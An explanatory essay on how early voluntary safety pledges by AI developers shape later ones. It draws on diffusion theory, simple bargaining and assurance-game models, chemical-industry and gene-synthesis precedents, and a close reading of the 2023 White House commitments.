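# How early voluntary agreements between AI developers shape later industry commitments

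## How one voluntary agreement can set the terms of the next

Since 2022 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety. They have promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share what they find with one another and with governments, and guard their models against theft. No law required most of this. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safe development. Later pledges include the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026.

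A later pledge may resemble an earlier one because the earlier one shaped it, or because the same companies, facing the same governments and the same incidents, would have written something similar anyway. Observers were unsure from the start what effect such pledges would have. Soon after the 2023 announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments might turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

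### What counts as a voluntary commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep. The most important developers here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Their commitments come in three kinds.

A company can adopt its own policy, usually a frontier safety framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These published frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies can also agree among themselves, as the founders of the Frontier Model Forum did and as chemical manufacturers did earlier with their Responsible Care programme. Or a government can convene the companies and announce what they agree to, as the White House did in 2023.

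*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, classes all of these as self-regulation, because the participants set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contract and pressure between companies. Economists who study pollution use the term more narrowly. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, reserve it for what a firm does alone, with no promise from the regulator in return. In a voluntary agreement, the regulator takes part and traditionally promises not to impose further rules. European and Japanese regulators tend to negotiate the content with firms, as the European Commission did with car makers over carbon dioxide emissions, while American agencies more often set the goals first and then invite firms to meet them.

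A pledge that a government organizes is usually some kind of exchange, even if nobody writes down the government's side. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak) lists what each party hopes to get. Firms want a lighter regulatory burden, a head start on skills their competitors will need later, and a way to show customers that they behave responsibly. Regulators want results with less confrontation and expense than ordinary rules involve.

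### Five elements for comparing agreements

Pledges that look alike in a press release can require quite different things. Most of the differences fall under five elements, which the 2023 White House commitments illustrate.

- Who the agreement covers. Seven companies signed, and the text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore sign and still have many models outside the agreement.
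- What the signatories promise. The seven promised, among other things, to share safety practices with one another and to develop ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images.
- The trigger, meaning the event or measurement that makes a promised action due. The companies promised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), but as Ee and O'Brien pointed out, they did not explain how the results would bear on a decision to release.
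- Who checks. An external evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or examines its safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several AI governance arrangements against conditions for legitimate authority, found that frontier developers' voluntary commitments relied on self-reporting alone.
- How a signatory may leave. Some texts contain an escape clause, a term that lets a developer relax a commitment, for instance if a rival does not match it. Without one, a developer can still revise its promise unilaterally, and the same paper records that developers do.

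The question of who checks affects how much the other four are worth. *Beyond Training* treats certain verification mechanisms as out of reach for an industry that regulates itself without an independent certifier, because an attestation means little unless a trusted third party backs it. The paper doesn't count a consortium that accredits laboratories or auditors as self-regulation, and accepts that such a body could change the assessment. Developers' own incentives are also a problem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews work by Schuett, who argued that the expense of pausing development gives developers strong reasons to comply only superficially. He proposed internal audit functions as a remedy.

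Three more terms help in tracing how these elements pass from one text to another. The first mover is the developer or group that makes a given kind of commitment before its rivals do. A template is an earlier text whose structure or wording a later one reuses. A benchmark here is an earlier commitment against which people judge later ones. A pledge can be a benchmark without being a template, since journalists may compare a new accord with an old pledge that the accord's drafters never read.

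### Five channels of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a term or practice from one company or agreement to others. Most of the theory comes from outside AI. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts that Walter Powell, a sociologist, noticed colourfully dressed business students changing into muted business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews. He and Paul DiMaggio developed such observations into a general argument about why organisations in the same field grow alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, names three processes that cause this: coercive, mimetic (imitation) and normative (the influence of professions).

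Political scientists reached a similar list while studying states. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a symposium on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, says policy diffusion occurs when prior choices in other countries systematically condition a government's decisions. It separates four mechanisms (coercion, competition, learning and emulation), and the review chapter *Transnational diffusion* uses the same four. AI developers are companies rather than states, and there are far fewer of them, so the theory needs some adjusting. Five channels seem to fit their case.

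The simplest way one agreement shapes the next is that developers copy existing text when they are unsure what to write. Nobody knows exactly what a good safety policy for a very capable model looks like, and writing one from nothing is slow, so a developer drafting its first frontier safety framework can reuse the headings and risk categories from a rival's. DiMaggio and Powell link growing similarity among organizations to unclear goals and poorly understood technology. Simmons and colleagues, drawing on the economics of learning, warn that when everyone follows a few leaders and sets aside what they privately know, the group often makes a worse choice than it could have. A developer that copies a framework can therefore miss the same problems the first developer missed.

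Competition for reputation works differently, because a developer looks worse for staying silent once a rival has made a promise. If one developer publishes the results of its dangerous-capability tests, large customers may ask its competitor for the same. Simmons and colleagues expect this pressure to operate between equals, so a developer should respond most to its direct competitors. Some evidence suggests that the pressure is uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored published frameworks and gave Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. It suggests that companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to document their risk management. It also offers other explanations, including that these companies have not prioritized applying their existing governance experience to their frameworks, and the scores alone cannot show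 which explanation is right. Competition can also weaken commitments. Simmons and colleagues describe how strict rules can hold among rival countries until one loosens its rules, which gives the others strong reasons to follow.

Terms also spread through people. An evaluation specialist who moves from one developer to another, or advises both, may bring the same thresholds and the same idea of what a proper test involves. The Frontier Model Forum gives staff of competing companies a standing place to agree on best practices. Simmons and colleagues discuss the Latin American economists who trained in Chicago and then liberalised their countries' economies, but they note that governments may have sent students to Chicago because they already wanted liberal policies. Similarly, a developer may hire a safety researcher because it has already decided to adopt a policy.

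Governments can influence voluntary agreements by convening companies, threatening them with harsher measures, or making one text the obvious reference point. Executive Order 14110, quoted in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), directed American officials to encourage allies to support commitments similar to those American companies had made. An ally that wanted its own pledge could then start from the American commitments.

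The last channel is codification, the writing of a voluntary term into law or an official code. A term that one company adopted first can then apply to rivals that never agreed to it. Company frameworks have informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act also gives industry a substantial role in shaping the technical standards and codes of practice on which the Act relies.

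In practice these channels overlap. Simmons and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell coercion from emulation when a powerful actor sets the example, and a White House pledge illustrates this well.

### What a company will accept: the threat of a law

Two small models describe the incentives more precisely. The first comes from environmental economics. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) examines firms that agree to cut pollution under the threat of legislation.

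Suppose that a law would cost a developer $100 million, and that it has a 40% chance of passing if the developer refuses a voluntary package. (All figures here are illustrative.) Refusing then costs 0.4 × $100 million = $40 million on average, and the developer does better by accepting any package that costs less. If the chance of a law is only 10%, the most it will accept is $10 million. In symbols, with *p* for the chance of the law, *L* for its cost and *c* for the cost of the package, the company accepts when

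*c* ≤ *p* × *L*.

Bargaining sets the terms of an agreement somewhere between the most the company will accept and the least the regulator will accept. In a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and that a stronger threat generally raises what the firm agrees to do. The result is weaker with several firms, because each would prefer that the others bear the cost of preventing legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that some firms in an industry may still find it worthwhile to join, so a pledge that only part of the industry supports can be stable.

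This condition explains the observation in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that voluntary alignment depends on political continuity. Suppose a developer accepts a $40 million package to avoid a 40% chance of a $100 million cost, and a change of government then cuts that chance to 10%. The developer is now paying $40 million to avoid an expected cost of $10 million, and no law holds it to the deal. It may keep its word for other reasons, such as reputation, but its original reason has mostly gone.

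Segerson and Miceli take the chance of a law as given. Fleckinger and Glachant let it vary, and that changes the picture for a series of agreements. In their model the firm first decides how much to do on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement, and if the talks fail it pushes for a law, choosing how much effort to spend on raising the chance of passage. The more the firm has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator tries less hard and *p* falls. If *s* is the cost of what the firm already does alone, the most it will accept in total becomes

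*p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *s*.

In the earlier example of a $100 million law, the ceiling is $40 million with a 40% threat and no prior measures. If the developer first spends $10 million on its own safety policy, and this lowers the threat to 20%, the ceiling becomes 0.2 × $100 million + 0.8 × $10 million = $28 million, including the $10 million already spent. The early policy therefore lowers the most the regulator can get by $12 million.

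In this way, an early commitment could weaken a later one through ordinary planning, without anyone acting in bad faith. The result depends on the assumptions, though. Fleckinger and Glachant find that a firm's own measures make society worse off when the regulator then negotiates an agreement, but better off when a law is the only instrument available. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is, the effect on welfare disappears. They also note that Lyon and Maxwell reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that the legislature acts before any agreement and that firms that sign receive a subsidy. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the chance of a law as the outcome of a contest between environmental and industry lobbies, and still finds that an agreement can do better than the mandatory limit. All of this work makes the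 big assumption that the regulator is trying to serve the public.

### What a company will keep: the assurance game

In the second model, two rival developers have made the same pledge, and each must decide whether to keep it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units, which are again only illustrative.

| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
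| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer keeps the pledge | 4 | 0 |
| Developer breaks the pledge | 3 | 2 |

A developer does best when it and its rival both keep the pledge, and worst when it keeps the pledge alone, bearing the delay and expense while the rival moves ahead. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side wants to cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

A developer does better by keeping the pledge if the probability that its rival will keep it, *q*, is above two-thirds. The expected payoff is 4*q* from keeping the pledge and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from breaking it, and 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q* only when *q* is above two-thirds. At 60% confidence, a developer expects 2.4 from keeping the pledge and 2.6 from breaking it, so it breaks the pledge. At 70%, it expects 2.8 from keeping the pledge and 2.7 from breaking it, so it keeps the pledge.

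The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both keep the pledge and one in which both break it, because neither gains by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other, so an earlier agreement can matter even if later ones reuse none of its wording. A record of kept promises raises *q*, as does an external evaluator whose reports a rival believes. A broken promise lowers it, perhaps even for pledges on different subjects. Simmons and colleagues make the related point that when several outcomes are stable among states, a powerful government's policy often becomes the focal point on which the others settle.

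Suppose an escape clause lets a developer stop soon after it sees a rival cheat, raising the payoff for being the only one to keep the pledge from 0 to 1. The expected payoff from keeping the pledge is then 1 + 3*q*, and the confidence needed to keep it drops from two-thirds to one-half. Such a clause makes a pledge easier to sign and, up to a point, easier to keep, but one defection can then release everyone from it.

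Much depends on whether this game is the right model. If the payoff for breaking the pledge while the rival keeps it were 5 instead of 3, breaking it would be the better choice at every value of *q*, so more confidence in the rival would not help. That is the prisoner's dilemma, where a pledge needs outside enforcement. Which game applies probably differs from term to term, since publishing a test report gives a rival very little advantage, while halting a training run might let the rival take the market.

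### Three views of what early pledges do

People who look at the same sequence of pledges disagree about what the early ones accomplished.

Some expect a race to the top, in which one company shows that a practice is workable, competitors match it to protect their reputations, and the industry has a norm years before a legislature could have produced one. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) reports supporters' argument that companies are often best placed to respond quickly to new technology and set norms that suit the context. The growth in frontier safety frameworks fits this account. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025.

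That figure counts documents, however, and the same update cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. International labour treaties offer a parallel, according to work by Strang and Chang that Simmons and colleagues cite. Many countries ratified treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues caution against reading this as bad faith, since a country may sincerely accept a norm it cannot yet afford.

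Others think the first agreement sets a low standard and delays legislation, so it matters a great deal who writes it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that the developers design the commitments, define the risks and select the criteria for evaluation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies asking for regulatory relief in return for voluntary cooperation. This is roughly the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, except that the companies propose it. But Europe, California and New York did pass laws, and lawmakers drew on company frameworks when they wrote them, which is a problem for this view. Its defenders can answer that a law modelled on a weak pledge makes the weakness permanent. Judging that answer would require some idea of what the legislators would have written otherwise.

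A third group doubts that early pledges matter much. In this view, incidents and government pressure drive the early terms, and new incidents and new pressure drive the later ones. Suppose a serious cyberattack leads three developers to promise outside testing within a month. The second and third look like imitators of the first, yet each may have been reacting to the attack. Simmons and colleagues make independent choice their null hypothesis, the explanation that stands until evidence overturns it, but they do not think that shared shocks are a sufficient explanation. Countries facing the same changes in world prices liberalised at different speeds and to different degrees, and Simmons and colleagues argue that governments watched one another while deciding how to respond. Whether AI developers do the same is an empirical question.

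### What would count as evidence of influence

Explicit citation is the easiest evidence of influence to find. If a new framework names an older one as its model, its drafters at least knew the older text. But drafters sometimes cite a document for its prestige, and they can borrow heavily from one without citing it, so citation is weaker evidence than it seems.

Distinctive shared wording is stronger evidence that one agreement influenced another. If two pledges use the same unusual definition or numerical threshold, they very likely have a common source, though that source may be a third document such as a government standard. A shared mention of red-teaming is not evidence of influence.

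Timing can rule out some explanations. A later text cannot have shaped an earlier one, and a very short gap also casts doubt on influence. The Frontier Model Forum appeared five days after the White House commitments, which is too little time to set up an industry body from scratch. The companies had probably been preparing it while they negotiated with the White House, in which case neither simply caused the other. The order in which companies adopt a practice is more informative than the gap between dates, and the tests that Simmons and colleagues propose for states apply fairly well to companies. If competition drives adoption, a first mover's closest rivals should follow soonest. If government pressure drives it, the companies that depend most on that government should follow soonest. If learning drives it, other companies should wait until the practice has visibly worked somewhere.

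If the same people helped draft both agreements, they could have carried a term from the first to the second, but the overlap alone doesn't show that they did, for the reason the Chicago economists illustrate. The evidence is much stronger when a drafter's known position appears in the second agreement but in none of the documents that came between.

Researchers tend to neglect the terms that failed to spread. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, complains that DiMaggio and Powell's success left their field with a one-sided interest in organisations growing alike. Terms that failed to spread are useful because they can be compared with others from the same agreement that did. In 2023 the same seven companies, under the same White House pressure, promised to work on identifying AI-generated audio and images but apparently not text, and they reached no common position on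 when to release model weights openly. If later agreements adopt one term from such a list but not another, general pressure on the industry cannot fully explain the difference, and it would then help to compare how burdensome each term would have been for the companies to keep.

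## Precedents before 2023: chemicals, gene synthesis and the first AI pledges

Other industries made voluntary safety agreements long before AI developers did. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful precedent because researchers have measured its effects. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order are closer to AI developers in that they too worry that a customer will misuse a powerful product.

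### Responsible Care and who joined it

Responsible Care started in Canada. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme for the American Chemistry Council, wrote in the trade magazine *Quality Digest* that Canadian producers conceived it in 1984 and introduced it to their members in 1986. She says the council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, date the American programme to October 1989.

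An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Accidents at careless companies therefore hurt careful ones too, which gave the large producers a reason to raise standards across the industry.

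Members of the association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to reach. Under the pollution code, for example, companies were to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association its findings, signed by the chief executive. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and antitrust rules limited how far it could punish one.

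Responsible Care spread widely anyway. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions of it in 45 countries by 2000 and report that other industries, including electricity, based similar programmes on it.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of those firms took part in the program in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

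Large factories emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each sector and year, King and Lenox therefore estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit, and scored each facility on the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and sector.

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than similar ones. Companies with higher scores were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger companies and those with well-known names.

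King and Lenox interpret the link with pollution as adverse selection. If a programme accepts anyone and outsiders can't see how members behave, clean companies gain little from joining. Membership is most valuable to the companies with the most to hide, because after an accident they can point to it as proof that they followed accepted practice. Once enough poor performers have joined, outsiders can infer very little from membership.

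The evidence that companies joined to deflect scrutiny is weaker than the evidence that members polluted more than nonmembers. The association required all its members to take part, so many of the heavy polluters may have already belonged for unrelated reasons. King and Lenox also found no sign that heavy polluters rushed to join after 1990 or that clean companies left.

Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement and may not have slowed it either. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly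 to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, this pressure on non-members did more good than membership did.

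The results for accidents are much more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A second method compared members with similar non-members and gave a smaller effect of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The results may differ from those for emissions because an accident also hurts the company, through injured staff and lost production, so companies may need less policing to follow rules that protect them.

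### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the American association overhauled the programme. Members now had to have outside auditors certify their management systems, at headquarters and at their plants, and to report performance data for publication. Phillips says that progress had levelled off in some areas, and that the programme's low standing with outsiders had led to calls for independent oversight. The law had also expanded, so the share of Responsible Care's requirements that went beyond it fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

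King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the industry had responded constructively to his research with Lenox after some resistance. He thinks the reforms helped. In later work, he and his colleagues found that participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

Studies of the certification requirement itself, which became mandatory in 2005, are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

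More than 60% of members had completed a voluntary peer review before the overhaul, so the new rule may have changed less than it appears. The scope of the audits probably matters more, because auditors certified that a company had the right kind of management system, and a company can have an excellent system for meeting a very modest target. Some members had raised a similar objection before the change, warning that the programme would become a paperwork exercise.

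King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators regulate one another. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had easier conditions than Responsible Care because it covered fewer companies and they competed less. King and Lenox still infer from the comparison that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge each company.

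### Gene synthesis: the same two checks since 2009

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers supply. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. That December a US government advisory board recommended that suppliers adopt uniform screening.

In November 2009 five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol. They put their combined share of global capacity at about 80% in an announcement carried by the news site Bionity (2009). Another industry group had presented its own code of conduct about two weeks earlier. Under the IGSC protocol, each member checks its customers and screens the complete sequence of every order against a database of regulated pathogens, according to IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis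 Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

The US government's 2010 guidance recommended the same two checks, on sequences and on customers, to all suppliers of double-stranded DNA. Officials had set up a working group on screening in 2007, two years before the protocol, so the similarity doesn't show that the government copied the companies. The government also influenced the companies. The IGSC said in testimony that its members would adopt the final guidance in full, even where that meant changing their practices. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* describes the protocol as supplying the practical detail for following the guidance.

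Suppliers outside the consortium could ignore all of this. Jason Gammack, writing as the head of a supplier that screens, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win orders from one that screens.

The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022. EBRC notes that a supplier must show that it can screen when it joins but never has to pass another test.

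The consortium's 80% share of capacity doesn't guarantee security, since a person with bad intentions needs only one small supplier that doesn't check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis devices should screen both orders and customers. For security, the share of companies seems a better measure than the share of capacity.

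In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids a financial reason to screen. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids, and the benchtop devices that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could still refuse to screen, but it would lose those customers. Oversight remained weak because suppliers attested to their own compliance. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, says that this allowed dangerous gaps and asks for audits and realistic tests.

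After a change of government, President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a US senator, wrote to the office that it was still unclear whether a new version existed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new federal policy as workable for federally funded science and calls on Congress to cover everyone else. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would do so, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

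| Text | Whom it binds | What backs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | Consortium members | A test on joining |
| US guidance, 2010 | Nobody | Nothing beyond the recommendation |
| Federal framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Loss of funding, though suppliers vouch for themselves |
| Senate bill, 2026 (proposed) | All gene synthesis suppliers | A requirement from the Commerce Department |

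The core term, screening both orders and customers, has remained from the 2009 protocol to the Senate bill, but its legal force has changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces this shift from best practice to funding condition and concludes that the 2025 executive order left the future of screening uncertain.

Suppliers that already screen have an interest in a screening law, because it would impose the same expense on competitors that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cites industry support as one reason mandatory screening has momentum, though she also warns of regulatory capture. She thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

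### The first pledges by AI developers

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained one of the most unusual early AI pledges. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger.

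This "assist" clause dealt with a race directly by having one competitor drop out. It also left nearly every judgement to OpenAI. If a rival put its own chance of success within two years at 60% and OpenAI put it at 40%, OpenAI would have had a strong commercial reason to prefer the lower figure, and the clause named no outsider to settle the disagreement. The details were to be worked out in case-by-case agreements.

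In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause and its cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The company's new principles, which Euronews (2026) reported on in April 2026, no longer included the promise.

In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It first published a small version and held back the largest, citing risks such as fake news and spam. Over the following months it released larger versions while looking for misuse, and it published the full model that November. By then, two graduate students had released their own replica. Staged release gave people some time to prepare, but it could not bind anyone outside OpenAI.

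Askell, Brundage and Hadfield took up the general problem the same year in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. The three argued that these pressures may be too weak for AI, in which case competition rewards developers that spend too little on safety. Rivals can still cooperate, and five conditions make it more likely:

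- Each developer trusts the others to cooperate.
- Everyone gains a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A developer that cooperates alone loses little.
- A developer that cheats on a cooperative rival gains little.
- Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

Trust corresponds to *q* in the assurance game above, and the other conditions correspond to its four payoffs. Moving any one payoff by one unit in the helpful direction lowers the confidence a developer needs from two-thirds to one-half. Developers that don't trust each other can therefore change the payoffs, for instance by sharing the benefits of joint safety research, or build trust by opening their work to oversight. The argument is theoretical, so it gives the direction of each condition's effect but not its size.

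In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for deploying them. The text required little when judged by the five elements used earlier to compare agreements.

- It addressed any organization that develops or deploys large language models, with no threshold for how capable a model had to be.
- It recommended that providers publish and enforce rules against misuse, evaluate models for harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses, and share what they learn about safety. It also covered the make-up of teams and the treatment of workers who label data.
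- It had no trigger. No test result would oblige a company to delay or withdraw a model.
- It appointed nobody to check whether companies followed it.
- It had no exit terms and didn't need any, since a company could simply stop following the advice.

Anthropic, Google's cloud business, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models all gave supporting statements. Support was easy to give because endorsers took on no duties. But it meant that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all backed the same list of good practices a year before they joined the White House commitments of July 2023.

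### What the precedents predict

These cases suggest that a term can remain in an agreement even when little is done to enforce it. To stay effective, it probably needs checks by someone outside the industry and some disadvantage for companies that don't join. Nuclear power came closest to having both, because a regulator could inspect plants and shut them down whether or not the operators cooperated with one another.

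An outside check has to cover what people care about. An auditor who confirms only that an AI developer has a procedure for testing its models would be doing roughly what Responsible Care's auditors did after 2005, and would probably achieve about as much. An evaluator who can run the tests and publish a bad result is closer to the "informed outsiders" that King and Lenox had in mind.

The pressure to join also has to be hard to remove. The 2024 screening framework put pressure on suppliers through federal research money, but a new president could order its replacement a year later. For AI, this suggests that developers will most readily keep promises that cost little or protect their own business. Expensive promises, such as delaying a release, should weaken first where a rival that never made them can take the developer's customers.

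## 2023: the White House commitments

In May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for the systems they were building. At the companies' request, the White House then held a meeting on cybersecurity threats. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet from that September, describes both meetings and lists 20 countries that the administration consulted on the commitments, including every other member of the G7.

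By 21 July, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022, had joined the original four. Several of the terms covered things these companies already did. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. Ee and O'Brien report that the US government had already briefed leading developers on cyber threats.

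### What the seven companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Five of them limit at least part of the promise to models "within scope", meaning those above a certain level of capability.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Restricted by scope? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Test models with staff and independent experts, with attention to weapons, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Yes |
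| Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for shared standards and best practices | No |
| Weight security | Limit access to unreleased model weights and watch for insider threats | Yes |
| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI systems to existing bug bounty programmes | In part |
| Labelling | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and build tools to detect them | Yes |
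| Public reports | Publish capabilities, limitations and safety test results | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | Support work on bias, privacy and child protection | No |
| Beneficial uses | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education | No |

The commitments vary a lot in detail. The one on red-teaming lists particular dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself. Companies agreed only "generally" in the one on societal risks to things like advancing privacy and protecting children, which almost any company could claim to be doing.

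Some of the publicity also overstated the agreement. According to the September fact sheet, the companies committed to sharing information with one another, with governments and with researchers, but in the detailed text they agreed only to "work toward" sharing it. Anyone who judged the companies by the fact sheet would therefore hold them to a stricter promise than they made.

The scope clause limited the model-specific commitments to models more powerful overall than any already released. The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the models a new one had to surpass. On the day of the announcement, those commitments therefore applied to no model the public could use. Read literally, the security commitment didn't require OpenAI to protect the weights of GPT-4.

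The clause also required little of companies behind the leaders. Suppose a single score could measure a model's power, and the best released model scores 100. If a company whose own best model scores 60 releases one that scores 80, the July wording does not commit it to red-teaming the new model or reporting on it, because 80 is below 100.

The White House changed this in September, when more companies signed. The new wording covered any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so it would include the model that scores 80. For the company with the industry's most advanced model, the two versions cover the same models. Neither version covers a small, cheap model that scores 50, even if far more people use it than the flagship.

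It also isn't clear whether the "current" frontier meant the frontier in July 2023 or at the time of each later release. The first reading would cover almost every major model released since then, while the second would cover only models that set a new record.

The companies committed to red-teaming only for "major" public releases and to reporting only for "significant" ones, so a developer could use a powerful new model internally for months before either duty applied. Nobody defined "major" or "significant". Ee and O'Brien add that the companies didn't say whether outside experts would test the final version of a model or an earlier one, which might change before release. Nor did they say whether senior managers had to see the results before approving a launch.

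Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the commitments. Only the commitment to publish reports gave outsiders a right to expect evidence, and companies could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

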